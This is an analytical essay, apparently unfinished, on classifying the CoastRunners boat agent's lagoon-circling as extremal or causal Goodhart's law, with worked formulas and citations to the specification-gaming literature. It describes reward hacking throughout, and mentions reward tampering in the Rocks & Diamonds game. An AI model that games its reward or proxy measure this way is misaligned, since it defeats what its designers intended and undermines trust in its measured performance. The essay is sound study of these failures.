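# Is the CoastRunners boat loop a case of Goodhart's law, and of which type?

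## What the boat did, and the four types of Goodhart failure

CoastRunners is a browser game in which the player races a speedboat against other boats. In December 2016, OpenAI reported that a program it had trained to play the game for points drove in circles in a lagoon instead of racing. The program hit the same three targets repeatedly and outscored human players without finishing the course. The case became a common example of an AI system that scores well on the measure its designers chose but fails to do what they intended.

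Writers on AI safety often cite the boat as an example of Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a statistical measure tends to become less informative once people use it to guide their decisions. Researchers later divided the law into four types, and they disagree about which one fits the boat. Some call it "extremal" Goodhart. Others think the points were a badly designed aid to learning, or that the designers rewarded the wrong thing, in which case Goodhart's law may not apply. The classification depends heavily on small details of the experiment.

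### The lagoon

Nearly everything public about the experiment comes from one short post, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *Incident 65*, lists that post as its only report.

Clark and Amodei wrote that most CoastRunners players understand the aim to be finishing the race quickly and preferably ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and does not directly reward finishing or progress around the track. OpenAI assumed that the score would still reflect the aim of finishing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for comparing learning systems on racing games. It did not report checking this assumption before training.

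The layout of the targets let a player score highly without completing the course. An isolated lagoon has enough room for a boat to turn in a large circle, and its three targets reappear after a boat knocks them over. The trained agent (a program that acts and learns from the results) circled there, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. OpenAI did not say whether fires and crashes reduced the score. If they did, the penalty was too small to outweigh the points from circling.

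In this report, the *goal* is what the designers wanted, which was to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The *proxy* is the measured quantity that training optimized in place of the goal, which was the game's score. *The loop* means circling the lagoon and hitting the three targets each time they reappear, and *the course* means following the racetrack to the finish.

OpenAI reported that the agent earned more points by looping than a player can earn by completing the course in the normal way, and that its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players. If the first claim is right, better driving would not have fixed the problem, because even a perfect racer would have scored less than the looping agent. The second claim alone leaves open that an excellent racer could finish first and also beat the agent on points.

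Combining the human and ceiling comparisons gives a lower bound on the human average. Let *L* be the agent's average score, *H* the human average and *C* the highest score available from normal racing. The human comparison gives *L* = 1.2*H*. If the ceiling comparison holds for the agent's average, and not only for its best runs, then *L* > *C*, so *H* > *C*/1.2. In that case, the human players averaged more than five-sixths of the highest score available from normal racing, so the agent did not outscore them merely because they played badly. This result depends on the ceiling figure, and OpenAI did not explain whether it got that figure by adding up the targets on the route, by watching strong runs or in some other way. It also did not say how many of the human players finished.

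### How the agent learned

In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning as trial and error in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over the long run. Their example is a household robot that gets a positive reward for putting a mug in the sink and a negative one for breaking it. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. Driving in the loop and following the course are both policies in this sense.

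In symbols, suppose that one play-through of a game, an *episode*, brings rewards *r*₁, *r*₂, and so on up to *r*ₜ at the last step. Training then searches for the policy with the highest expected total

*R* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ.

(Many algorithms give later rewards somewhat less weight.) The designers' purpose influences this sum only through the choice of rewards.

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), which announced the software behind the boat experiment, describes agents that start from scratch, act at random, and gradually repeat whatever led to reward over tens of millions of trials. OpenAI did not describe how the boat's loop emerged, but one guess is that the boat sometimes hit a target while wandering, and training made the preceding moves more likely. Where targets came back, the same moves would have earned reward again.

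It is also unclear whether the boat agent started from human play. In *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games*, an introduction to the project for game developers, Clark wrote that OpenAI seeded its agents with examples of good human play, because an agent that must perform a long series of actions before its first reward tends to get stuck. He did not mention the boat. He and Amodei later listed imitating human players among the things that might have kept the agent on the course, which suggests that this agent was not seeded that way, though they do not say so.

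Clark's introduction also states the assumption behind the boat experiment in everyday terms. He told the developers that reinforcement learning works by rewarding correct courses of action, "like gaining a high score". That assumption seems to have caused no trouble in another racing game, Neon Racer. The agent there learned to hit the red cars, avoid the purple ones and use the boost, and Clark counted its top scores as mastery. In CoastRunners, the boat got a high score without taking a correct course of action.

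### Where the reward came from

Universe let an agent use a computer roughly as a person does. The agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back key presses and mouse movements, with no access to the program's internals. With old Atari games, researchers could read a player's success from the machine's memory, but Flash games, the small browser games that made up most of the first release, store this information in too many different ways. Many of them show a score on the screen, so OpenAI built a neural network to recognize the digits, and the software passed the resulting number to the agent as its reward. The first release had 1,000 Flash games, of which 100 had reward functions. OpenAI said that reinforcement learning had worked on several racing games after standard adjustments such as reward normalization, which means rescaling rewards to a manageable size.

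Clark and Amodei do not describe how the agent was connected to CoastRunners, but this arrangement was meant for browser games with a running score, such as this one. If it was used here, the agent could see the track, the rival boats and the flames on the screen, but was trained only to increase one number in the display. That number came from the game's existing scoring system, which OpenAI had not written.

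OpenAI's public code gives an idea of what the agent could see and do. According to the documentation for OpenAI's *universe* software library, each step returns a screen image, a reward and a flag that marks whether the episode has ended. The game runs in real time and does not wait for the agent to decide. OpenAI also released a simple starter agent, whose *envs.py* file sets Flash games to a grey image of 128 by 200 pixels, five frames a second and, by default, six possible actions (four arrow keys, the X key or no key). It is not known whether the boat agent ran on this code, but if it ran on anything similar, its precisely timed circling was a fair achievement.

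The rules of the game are harder to establish than the software. JoriGames' *Coast Runners*, an undated page on a games portal, advertises nine circuits and tells the player to reach the finish line first. It does not mention targets, points, a time limit, a bonus for finishing, or what ends a race. A promotional blurb is weak evidence about the version OpenAI used, and no fuller rulebook seems to be available.

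This gap matters because the targets keep reappearing, so an agent that could circle forever would have an unlimited score. OpenAI reported an average only 20 percent above the human one, so something must have ended the agent's episodes, perhaps a time limit in the game or a cutoff in the software. Suppose the loop yields *p* points a second and an episode lasts *T* seconds. Ignoring the time it takes to reach the lagoon, the loop earns about *pT* points. If a race ends at the finish line and the course yields at most *C* points, the loop scores higher whenever *T* > *C*/*p*. In a short enough episode, following the course would have scored more than the loop, and in a long one the loop's lead could have been ten times what it was. The 20 percent therefore depends partly on episode length and should not be read as a measure of how badly the score represented racing.

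A finishing bonus is less of a worry, because the ceiling comparison covers every normal completion of the course and so already includes any such bonus.

Other missing facts are more relevant to Goodhart's law. OpenAI published no learning curves (plots of performance against training time), which could have shown whether the agent first improved at racing and later moved to the lagoon, or went there from the beginning. It also gave no finishing rates for the agent at any stage. For the human players, it gave one relative figure without the number of players or the spread of scores, so readers can't tell from the post whether the people who scored higher also raced better.

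### Goodhart's law and its four types

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, stated the law in a 1975 paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The looser, popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, cites this version alongside the boat. Both versions describe a change from an earlier state, in which the regularity had been observed or the measure had been good.

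In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say that a *Goodhart effect* occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Most of the later argument relies on this definition. They concede that people now use "Goodhart's law" so widely that its meaning may have become ambiguous, and that their own categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

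Those categories go back to Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), in which he argued that a proxy can fail under optimization through at least four mechanisms. He illustrated all four with basketball. Below, *G* is the goal and *M* is the proxy.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest type and the hardest to avoid. Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. If *M* = *G* + noise, an option with a very high *M* probably has a high *G*, but it probably also has positive noise, so *G* will tend to be lower than *M*. If *G* and the noise are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, an *M* of 10 gives an expected *G* of only 5. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball and correlates with ability, but the best player is 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Choosing the option with the highest *M* is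 still the best choice if *M* is the only information available.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches a region where the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. Garrabrant also gives a geometrical example, in which *M* and *G* rise together across a cloud of points and every point outside a large circle is discarded. In a small sample, the point with the highest *M* tends to have a high *G* as well. In an enormous sample, the point with the highest *M* is at the edge of the circle, where *M* is as large as it can be and *G* is close to zero, even though the two are still correlated across the cloud.

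Causal Goodhart depends on how someone raises the proxy. If *G* causes *M*, or a third factor causes both, the two will correlate, but raising *M* by a route that does not pass through *G* or the shared cause leaves *G* unchanged. Garrabrant gives the example of a person who wants to be taller (the goal), notices that height correlates with basketball skill (the proxy), and starts practising basketball. Practice does not make the person taller. Garrabrant notes that the failure disappears when one selects cases that already have a high proxy value instead of producing the high value. For example, a scout looking for tall people will find many among good players.

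Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party. When someone optimizes for a proxy, others with different goals have a reason to tie their own goals to the proxy, which breaks its link to the original goal. Once teams select for height, aspiring professional players may lie about their height. Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

In the boat's case, *M* is the score and *G* is finishing quickly and ahead of the others. At first sight, more than one type of Goodhart failure fits. The boat's score was higher than anything the course can yield, so it looks like an extreme value, as Wadlow's height was. But the boat earned its points in a lagoon, which also looks like raising the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal, as practice improves someone's basketball without making them taller. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the types often occur together, so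 both might apply. It's also possible that none does, because OpenAI assumed that score went with finishing and did not report having observed it. If that relationship never existed, it could not have collapsed.

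## The case for extremal Goodhart

In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kumar (2019) argue that the boat is a case of extremal Goodhart. The boat race is one of the examples they use as they try to match the four types of Goodhart's law to another way of sorting AI safety problems.

They start from the idea that people usually choose a proxy whose highest value falls on the behaviour they want. In the boat race, however, following the track is only a *local maximum* of the score, meaning that it scores higher than similar behaviours. The agent finds the loop, which is the *global maximum*, the highest score of all. They argue that reaching the loop extrapolates the reward function "outside the training domain that it was designed for", where its correlation with the goal no longer holds. They therefore classify the failure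 as extremal Goodhart, specifically a change in regime.

### Where the error came in

The other scheme sorts safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini had published it the year before, as Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Its specification category compares what the designers wish for (the ideal specification), the objective they state (the design specification) and the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour (the revealed specification). Krakovna and Kumar added two steps. The model specification comes between ideal and design, and is the best proxy that the chosen formalism can express. The implementation specification comes between design and revealed, and is the code that runs, including the game's code.

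For the boat, the ideal is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The model specification would be the reward function over game states that best captures this, perhaps one that rewards finishing time and place. The design specification is the score. As far as anyone has reported, the code worked properly. The game counted the targets, training raised the count, and the agent's behaviour showed that it was pursuing targets. (Krakovna and Kumar place tampering, where an agent exploits implementation flaws to alter its own reward, further down the chain and under causal Goodhart.) So the error arose between the model and design specifications, when OpenAI chose the score although a better reward was expressible. Krakovna and Kumar assign that gap to extremal Goodhart, and the gap between the ideal and model specifications to regressional Goodhart.

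They were not sure that the model specification is the right dividing line. A badly chosen formalism can also depart systematically from the designers' wishes, and the result may then be extremal too. The position of the error in the chain is therefore suggestive at best, and the classification has to rest on how the score and the goal diverged.

### Two ways to leave the ordinary region

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two subtypes. In *model insufficiency*, someone adopts a simplified proxy that is accurate enough near the cases it was based on, and optimization moves away from those cases. Their simple model is

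*M* = *G*(*s*) + *G*′(*s*),

where *s* is the state of the system and the second term is the error that the simplification brings in. Unlike the noise in regressional Goodhart, this error depends on where the system is. Suppose that the goal is really *v* − 0.01*v*², and that someone who has only seen small values of *v* uses *v* itself as the proxy. At *v* = 5 the error is 0.25, which is easy to overlook. At *v* = 100 the proxy stands at 100 and the goal at zero. A single relationship holds throughout, and the proxy is a poor approximation of it at the far end.

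In a *change in regime*, there are two relationships. The formula is

*G* = *M* + *x* when *M* ≤ *a*, and *G* = *M* + *y* when *M* > *a*.

The proxy may be perfectly good up to the threshold *a* and misleading beyond it. If *x* is 0, *a* is 100 and *y* is −100, raising the proxy from 100 to 101 lowers the goal from 100 to 1. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the link between measured wind speed and damage changes at the top of the scale.

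Krakovna and Kumar apply the term "model insufficiency" to side effects. If a robot's reward ignores a vase, breaking the vase and walking round it score equally well. Most of the top-scoring behaviours may then be unwanted, but the wanted behaviour is still among them. In CoastRunners, by OpenAI's account, the wanted behaviour scored lower than the loop.

The way points accrue also fits a change in regime. Along the course, a boat has to move forward to hit more targets, so its score rises with its progress in the race, at least roughly. In the lagoon, the same three targets reappear, so the score rises with time spent circling and no longer indicates progress, even though the scoring rule is the same.

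### The highest score a racer can get

Neither paper gives a value of *a* for the boat, but OpenAI's ceiling comparison supplies a natural one. Let *a* be *C*, the highest score available from completing the course in the normal way. Then, by definition, no run that scores above *a* can be a normal finish.

This seems to be the strongest version of the extremal case. It requires no assumptions about noise or how scores are distributed among human players, and it explains why more optimization made things worse. An optimizer too weak to exceed *C* might have produced a racer, but exceeding *C* ruled out a normal race. The argument depends on OpenAI's unexplained ceiling figure.

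The formula doesn't fit the loop exactly. If *x* and *y* are constants, the goal starts rising again above the threshold, by one unit for every extra point. That doesn't happen in the loop, because a boat that hits its three targets more neatly gets no nearer the finish line. The idea of two regions with different relationships still applies, and Manheim and Garrabrant present the formula only as a simple model.

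The threshold also doesn't neatly divide success from failure. A clumsy agent could circle the lagoon and score less than *C*, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the boat was racing. A boat could also circle the lagoon once, collect three extra targets, and finish the race, conceivably still in first place, with slightly more than *C*. In that case the designers might have lost very little. A score above *C* can't be evidence of racing alone, and the reported agent scored above *C*.

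### Why regressional Goodhart is too weak

The score was an imperfect proxy, so some regressional Goodhart was bound to be present. But regressional Goodhart predicts a different kind of failure from the boat's loop, so it doesn't remove the need for an explanation involving regimes or thresholds.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out what noise alone can do. Write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *Z*, where *Z* is noise independent of the goal and both are normally distributed. The expected goal, given a proxy value *m*, is

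E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = E[*G*] + (*m* − E[*G*] − E[*Z*]) × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*Z*)).

The fraction at the end is the variance of the goal divided by the sum of the variances of the goal and the noise, so it lies between 0 and 1. If both averages are zero and the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and raising the proxy from 10 to 20 raises the expected goal from 5 to 10. If the noise has nine times the variance of the goal, the fraction is one tenth, and the expected goal rises from 1 to 2. More noise therefore shrinks the expected gain from optimizing the proxy but never turns it into a loss.

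Gao and colleagues used this result to interpret an experiment with language models. They used a large reward model (a network that scores answers) in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The score the large model gave the language model's answers rose and then fell. They concluded that either the noise violated the result's assumptions or another type of Goodhart failure occurred.

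If noise were the only problem, the boat's case would be something like picking the top scorer from a crowd of racers and finding a good driver who had been lucky with the targets. He might finish second, but one would not expect him to be circling in a lagoon with his boat on fire. The top scorer would also still be the best bet, whereas OpenAI would have been better served by a lower-scoring agent that finished the race.

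The lagoon points are a systematic error rather than noise with an unusual distribution. They aren't independent of the goal, because circling takes time away from racing, and an agent that has learned the timing can collect them in run after run. The extremal category covers this kind of systematic error, which gets worse in exactly the states the optimizer moves toward.

### How extreme is 20 percent?

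A score 20 percent above the human average does not sound extreme, and the agent's margin over the ceiling *C* may have been even smaller. If the human players averaged no more than *C*, the agent's score was at most 20 percent above *C* and could have been only just above it.

The size of the boat's 20 percent lead is a poor guide to whether the failure was extremal, however. Robert Wadlow was only about 27 percent taller than a seven-footer, and his disorder mattered more than his height. Human heights do cluster tightly, so 27 percent is a long way out, and without the spread of the game scores, nobody can say how far out 20 percent was. Garrabrant remarks in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that patterns tend to break "at simple joints", and the highest score a boat can get by racing is such a joint. The same circling would also have scored far more in a longer episode, and it would be odd if that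 changed the type of failure.

The drawback of this reply is that it shifts the emphasis from an unusual score to unusual behaviour, and almost any exploit of a reward is unusual behaviour. The threshold keeps the category from including them all. If the agent had circled for fewer points than a competent racer earns, it would have looked stuck, and nobody would have had reason to blame the trouble on pushing the score too high.

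### Outside which domain?

A more serious objection to Krakovna and Kumar's phrase about the training domain is that the agent trained in the lagoon, and there was no separate test in which it met something new. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the smaller reward models learned from a fixed set of comparisons, so it makes sense to ask whether a later answer resembles anything in that set. The CoastRunners score is a rule of the game rather than something learned from examples. It counts targets in the lagoon as accurately as anywhere else, so nothing was extrapolated in the usual machine-learning sense.

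OpenAI did extrapolate when it inferred good racing from a high score. The relevant domain is then the kind of run for which that inference seemed safe. Clark and Amodei give some indication of which runs they had in mind when they write that "the vast majority of humans would seek to complete the racecourse". Among players who are trying to finish, a higher score might well go with a better race. The agent was not trying to finish, so its runs fell outside that group even though they took place inside the game.

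On this reading, it matters little that OpenAI did not write the scoring rule. The game's makers may have been happy for players to detour into the lagoon, but OpenAI used the score as a proxy for finishing, so its expectations set the domain.

Dharna and colleagues conclude from the case that one cannot analyse a reward function alone and must consider the whole environment, including the details that determine how achievable the reward is. Anyone who had studied the layout of the targets could have found the lagoon before training began, so the failure looks like an ordinary oversight. It also fits extremal Goodhart, because OpenAI judged the score by the runs it expected and then optimized over every run the game allowed.

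Theoretical work also supports the idea that a proxy can fail in this way without anything new entering the environment. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies then form a flat-sided shape with no dents. The expected proxy reward rises steadily in one direction across this shape, and the goal has its own direction. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, training on the proxy at first improves the goal as well. When training reaches the edge of the shape, a limit on what a policy can do forces it to turn and continue along the edge. After the turn, the proxy keeps rising, but the goal may fall.

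That turn is a fair illustration of a regime change in a fixed, fully known environment. In tests on small artificial worlds, with 30,400 data points, Karwowski and colleagues found that performance on the goal ended below its earlier peak in 19.3 percent of cases. Their definition requires this performance to rise before it falls, and we don't know whether the boat's racing ever improved.

The extremal case survives this objection as a narrower claim about which runs OpenAI had in mind. It then also requires that score and racing went together within those runs, which OpenAI assumed.

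### Is the course a local maximum?

Krakovna and Kumar suppose that the course is a local maximum, but nobody has shown this. OpenAI's ceiling comparison establishes that the course is not the global maximum, since the loop scores higher. The comparison does not cover behaviours close to the course, and whether the course is a local maximum depends heavily on which behaviours count as close.

On the geometry just described, the claim is false. Because the shape has no dents and the reward rises steadily across it, every local maximum is also a global one. To see this without the geometry, imagine an agent that loops in a small fraction ε of its races and follows the course in the rest. If the course earns *C* and the loop earns *L*, its average score is

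(1 − ε)*C* + ε*L* = *C* + ε(*L* − *C*),

which is above *C* however small ε is. An agent that loops in one race out of a thousand is hardly different from one that never does, and it already scores more.

Training makes small changes to a neural network's weights, which change how it steers from moment to moment, rather than mixing whole strategies like this. Following the course could be a local peak in the sense that a boat that wanders halfway to the lagoon and back may lose points. But if the race leaves time to spare, a boat could circle once, finish late and still come out ahead on points, so the course may not be a local peak. Which is true depends on the missing rules of the game.

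They would also show whether the loop is the global maximum. DeepMind (2020) wrote that the reward for hitting blocks had changed "the optimal policy" to going in circles, but gave no calculation. Circling for a whole episode earns about *pT*, as before. If a full run of the course takes *f* seconds, circling until *f* seconds remain and then racing earns about *p*(*T* − *f*) + *C*. The mixed plan earns more whenever *C*/*f* is greater than *p*, that is, whenever the course gives points faster than the lagoon. The agent settled on circling, which is some evidence that the lagoon gave points faster, but training can easily miss a better plan.

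The nearest thing to a test is *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026), which used a much simpler, gridworld version of the boat race. An agent moves cell by cell around a small square track, gaining 3 points for moving clockwise into a cell marked with an arrow and losing 1 point for every step. It can therefore collect points without making progress by stepping on and off the same arrow. The researchers trained ten agents on true progress around the track, and all ten learned to follow it. They then changed the networks' weights little by little, looking for different behaviour while holding the agents' points roughly constant. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single arrow, with no net progress.

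So in that game a path of small changes leads from following the track to exploiting the reward, with no valley of low scores to cross. But the gridworld is a special case because both behaviours earn half a point per step. A lap takes eight steps and passes four arrows, for 12 − 8 = 4 points, and stepping on and off an arrow earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps. Following the track is therefore already a global maximum there, and the pattern is closer to Krakovna and Kumar's vase example than to their boat example. The result can't show whether a valley separates the course from the loop in CoastRunners, where the loop scored higher.

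The threshold argument for extremal Goodhart requires only that the agent scored higher than any normal finish could, which OpenAI reported. It doesn't require that following the course be a local maximum. If it is, that would help explain how the score can look sound to people who consider only slightly better or worse ways of racing, and it would suggest that an agent that started out following the course might have kept doing so.

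## The case for causal Goodhart

A score above the maximum possible in normal racing shows that the agent wasn't racing normally, but not how it got that score. The causal reading offers an explanation. Moving along the track causes the boat both to hit targets, which earn points, and to approach the finish line, as the designers wanted. Circling in the lagoon also earns points, but it brings the boat no closer to the finish.

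No published source appears to classify the boat as causal Goodhart. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on general-purpose AI systems, treats it as the canonical example of an AI system exploiting a loophole, and so of Goodhart's law, but doesn't name a type. Still, the boat fits Garrabrant's definition of causal Goodhart fairly well. Progress around the course is the third factor that normally raises both the score (the proxy) and the chance of finishing the race (the goal), and circling raises the score without that progress.

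### Two ways to earn points

Let *d* be the distance a boat covers along the course and *n* the number of extra hits it makes on reappearing targets in the lagoon. If the course yields about *a* points per unit of distance and each extra hit yields *b*, the score is roughly

*M* = *ad* + *bn*.

The goal depends on *d* and how quickly it grows, but not on *n*. A player heading for the finish would normally keep *n* at or near zero, so a higher score would mean more progress. The looping agent kept *d* small and drove *n* up. Because an episode has a limited length, the time it spent increasing *n* left less time to increase *d*, so the loop actively harmed the goal.

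Dharna and colleagues ask whether the agent would still have learned to circle if the targets had stood slightly differently or the track had had no lagoon. In terms of the formula, removing the lagoon removes *bn* and leaves progress as the only source of points. An agent that then learned to race would be good evidence for this account, but OpenAI did not report trying it. (Dharna and colleagues mention a parallel from a cooperative game, in which a team of agents found a way to exploit their opponents' regenerating shields.)

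The causal account also covers a clumsy agent that circles for fewer points than a good racer earns, a case the ceiling argument misses. The agent's score would not be extreme, but it would still be earning points in a way that bypasses the goal.

### Which kind of causal Goodhart?

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of causal Goodhart by the variable that someone, whom they call the regulator, chooses to set.

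In a *shared cause intervention*, the regulator raises a common cause of the goal and the metric. Their example is a teacher who trains general test-taking skills before two tests whose results usually correlate. Both scores may rise, but the correlation between them weakens because the skill that linked them varies less. In CoastRunners the common cause is progress, but the agent neglected it. If the agent had pushed progress as high as it could, it would have raced.

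In an *intermediary intervention*, the goal influences some variable *X*, *X* influences the metric, and the regulator sets *X* directly. OpenAI described the goal as finishing the race, which doesn't fit this definition because finishing can't cause target hits that come before it. The case fits loosely if progress is treated as the goal instead, because progress influences target hits, target hits influence the score, and the agent raised the number of target hits.

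*Metric manipulation* means setting the metric directly without changing anything else, as when a teacher changes the grades. The boat agent had to hit the targets to raise its score, so it didn't manipulate the metric in this sense.

A fourth pattern fits much better. Manheim and Garrabrant call it an *ignored additional cause*, and their simple model is

*M* ~ normal(*X* + *G*, σ²),

which means that the metric scatters around the sum of the goal and some other factor *X* that the regulator overlooked. Extra hits in the lagoon are such a factor. But they list this pattern among the *non-causal* effects, on the assumption that the regulator only selects from existing cases. If *X* behaves like the error the regulator expected, it makes regressional Goodhart worse. If it is distributed differently, the result is model insufficiency, and if it contains some nonlinearity, the result is a change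 in regime. Those last two are the subtypes of extremal Goodhart.

The same pattern appears in their discussion of incentives, where an agent finds an ignored cause that was "unobserved or constant" in the situation the regulator had considered, and changes it to raise the metric. They call this causal Goodhart by metric manipulation. This fits the boat closely, because extra hits were constant at about zero in the races OpenAI seems to have had in mind. Whether an overlooked cause makes a failure extremal or causal therefore depends on whether someone selects high scores or acts to produce them.

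### The untouched score counter

Krakovna and Kumar use the term causal Goodhart only for tampering. In their diagram, the proxy depends on both the goal and a second variable *W* that is unrelated to the goal. *W* might be the parameters of the reward function, human feedback, or the status of a shutdown button. Their example is a small game called Rocks & Diamonds, in which the agent is supposed to deliver diamonds to a goal area. The agent can raise its reward without delivering any diamonds by changing the reward function so that rocks count too.

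If OpenAI used digit-reading software in CoastRunners, the equivalent would be an agent that made the software misread the number on the screen. That did not happen, and the game awarded every point under its own rules.

This is a real difference. After tampering, the reward no longer measures what the designers told it to measure, whereas the CoastRunners score went on counting targets throughout. It matters to a programmer deciding whether to repair the code or choose another reward. It is harder to see why it should matter to the causal classification. Krakovna and Kumar define causal Goodhart as the agent intervening to maximize the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, and this definition doesn't mention code or bugs. Circling and rewriting a reward function both raise the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. (Strictly, circling does affect the goal, by using up time, but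 it would be strange if making things worse disqualified it.)

Garrabrant wrote that he could not "think of a good AI example" of causal Goodhart. He thought that most AI systems don't act in the kind of environment where it would be a problem, and that those that do can easily avoid it. OpenAI had published its account of the boat the year before, but he doesn't mention it in that passage, so his remark doesn't show that he had considered the boat and rejected it.

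Gao and colleagues later gave an AI example in which informative answers tend to be both long and good. A reward model may learn to score answers by length, and optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no better. Padding an answer is similar to circling the lagoon. But answer length is also their example of extremal Goodhart, supposing that longer answers are better within the training data and stop being better somewhere beyond it. Answer length can therefore illustrate either type, depending on why it correlated with quality.

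### Whose mistake?

Garrabrant's human examples are people who misunderstand how to get what they want, such as someone who eats caviar to become rich. The boat agent made no such mistake, because it was trained to get points and got them.

Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a small test in which the agent itself can make the mistake. A dog in Scotland wants to walk in the sun without its coat, and its second choice is to walk in the rain with it. Air pressure influences both the barometer reading and the weather during the walk, and each follows the pressure nine times in ten. The dog can't see the pressure, but it can see the barometer and press a button that sets the reading to high, which doesn't affect the weather. The dog gets 8 points for sun without a coat, 4 for rain with one and −8 for either wrong choice, with an optional penalty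 of 1 for each period it stays indoors.

Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each. DQN learns from a stored mixture of past experience. All ten of its dogs learned to press the button when the reading was low and go out without a coat when it was high, for an average reward of 2.05. A2C learns only from its current policy. All ten of its dogs learned to wait for a real high reading, for an average reward of 4.15. When Ashton let the dogs see the pressure, DQN found the best strategy every time. Ashton suspected that DQN's stored experience mixed real high readings with faked ones because it didn't record whether the dog had pressed the button.

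Ashton classifies the button as metric manipulation. But the dog's error reduced its reward, while the boat's loop earned more reward than racing. If causal Goodhart requires the *learner* to confuse a correlation with a cause, the boat isn't a case of it. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi also focus on the learner in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, concluding that learning on a causal structure without taking it into account can misalign the proxy and the goal. In the boat's case, it was the designers who overlooked part of the causal structure.

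Ashton doesn't classify the boat, but argues that in most known AI cases the system learns to maximize the metric instead of the programmer's ultimate goal, and labels these cases "Shared-Cause". This is confusing, because shared cause is a kind of causal Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, yet Ashton then says that AI research had not explicitly identified causal Goodhart in its failure cases.

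In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim wrote that a mistaken view of the causal structure can lead to regressional or extremal Goodhart, but that "this is not causal Goodhart". He reserves the causal type for cases where an action changes the causal structure. When a reader later asked whether this excludes a person who relies on a faulty causal model and so tells an AI to optimize something bad, Manheim said it does. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it assumed that points would reflect racing, so his answer is the best direct evidence that one of the people who defined causal Goodhart would not apply it to the boat.

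He also expected no causal failures in toy worlds, because people specify those worlds well and choose the available actions with the causes in mind. That reason is weaker here than he supposed, because CoastRunners is a toy world whose designers missed an important cause. He allowed one possible exception, a second-hand story about an OpenAI system that was given a web browser and a mouse and crashed the whole system.

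Mateusz, writing up work done at Convergence Analysis, points out that, strictly speaking, nobody can change a causal diagram by acting on the variables in it. The structure only appears to change when the diagram left something out. The boat followed the same rules in the lagoon as on the track, so the full diagram never changed. The simpler diagram behind OpenAI's assumption, in which points came only from progress, was wrong. On this view, Manheim's distinction between a designer's mistaken diagram and an action that changes the structure is hard to maintain for the boat.

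Mateusz's own typology doesn't settle the classification either. In a healthy case, an intervention affects the target, and the target affects the measure. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the intervention also has a direct link to the measure, and causal Goodhart occurs when, for example, the intervention doesn't affect the target. Extremal Goodhart is a mistake about how strongly, or in which direction, one variable affects another. If the intervention is "train for points", it could improve racing but can also raise the score by getting the boat to circle the lagoon, which would make the failure regressional. If the intervention is "circle the lagoon", it does nothing to help the boat finish, which sounds causal. But circling uses up racing time, so one could say it does affect finishing, in the wrong direction, which would make the failure extremal.

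### Sampling the top scorers

Garrabrant observes that causal Goodhart disappears when one samples cases with a high proxy value instead of acting to produce them. This observation can be used as a practical test.

Suppose OpenAI had collected races by human players and picked the highest-scoring ones. OpenAI thought the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, so the top scorers probably would have finished, although OpenAI published no data on this. The failure would not have appeared, so the boat loop meets the test for causal Goodhart.

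If OpenAI had sampled from every policy the game allows, the highest scores would have come from loops or other ways of collecting extra points, because the loop beats any normal finish. The failure would remain, so by Garrabrant's test it must belong to one of the other types.

Even the answer from the human sample is less clear than it seems, because it depends on how many of the top scores are considered. In 1,000 races, for example, 990 players might try to finish while 10 discover the lagoon and stay there. If those 10 score above *C*, the ceiling for a normal race, then the top 1 percent of races contains no finishers, but the top 10 percent still consists mostly of players who tried to finish.

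Restricting the sample to scores below *C* removes the 10 lagoon races, but also removes every score as high as the agent's. For scores that high, the test supports the causal reading much less than the simple comparison with human racers suggests.

### Does training select or intervene?

The sampling test depends on a distinction that Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) made more explicit. A *selection* process tries options, gets feedback on each, and keeps the best. It can return to an earlier option, and only the final choice matters. A *control* process follows a single path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile. It gets one flight, and each adjustment it makes affects what it can do next.

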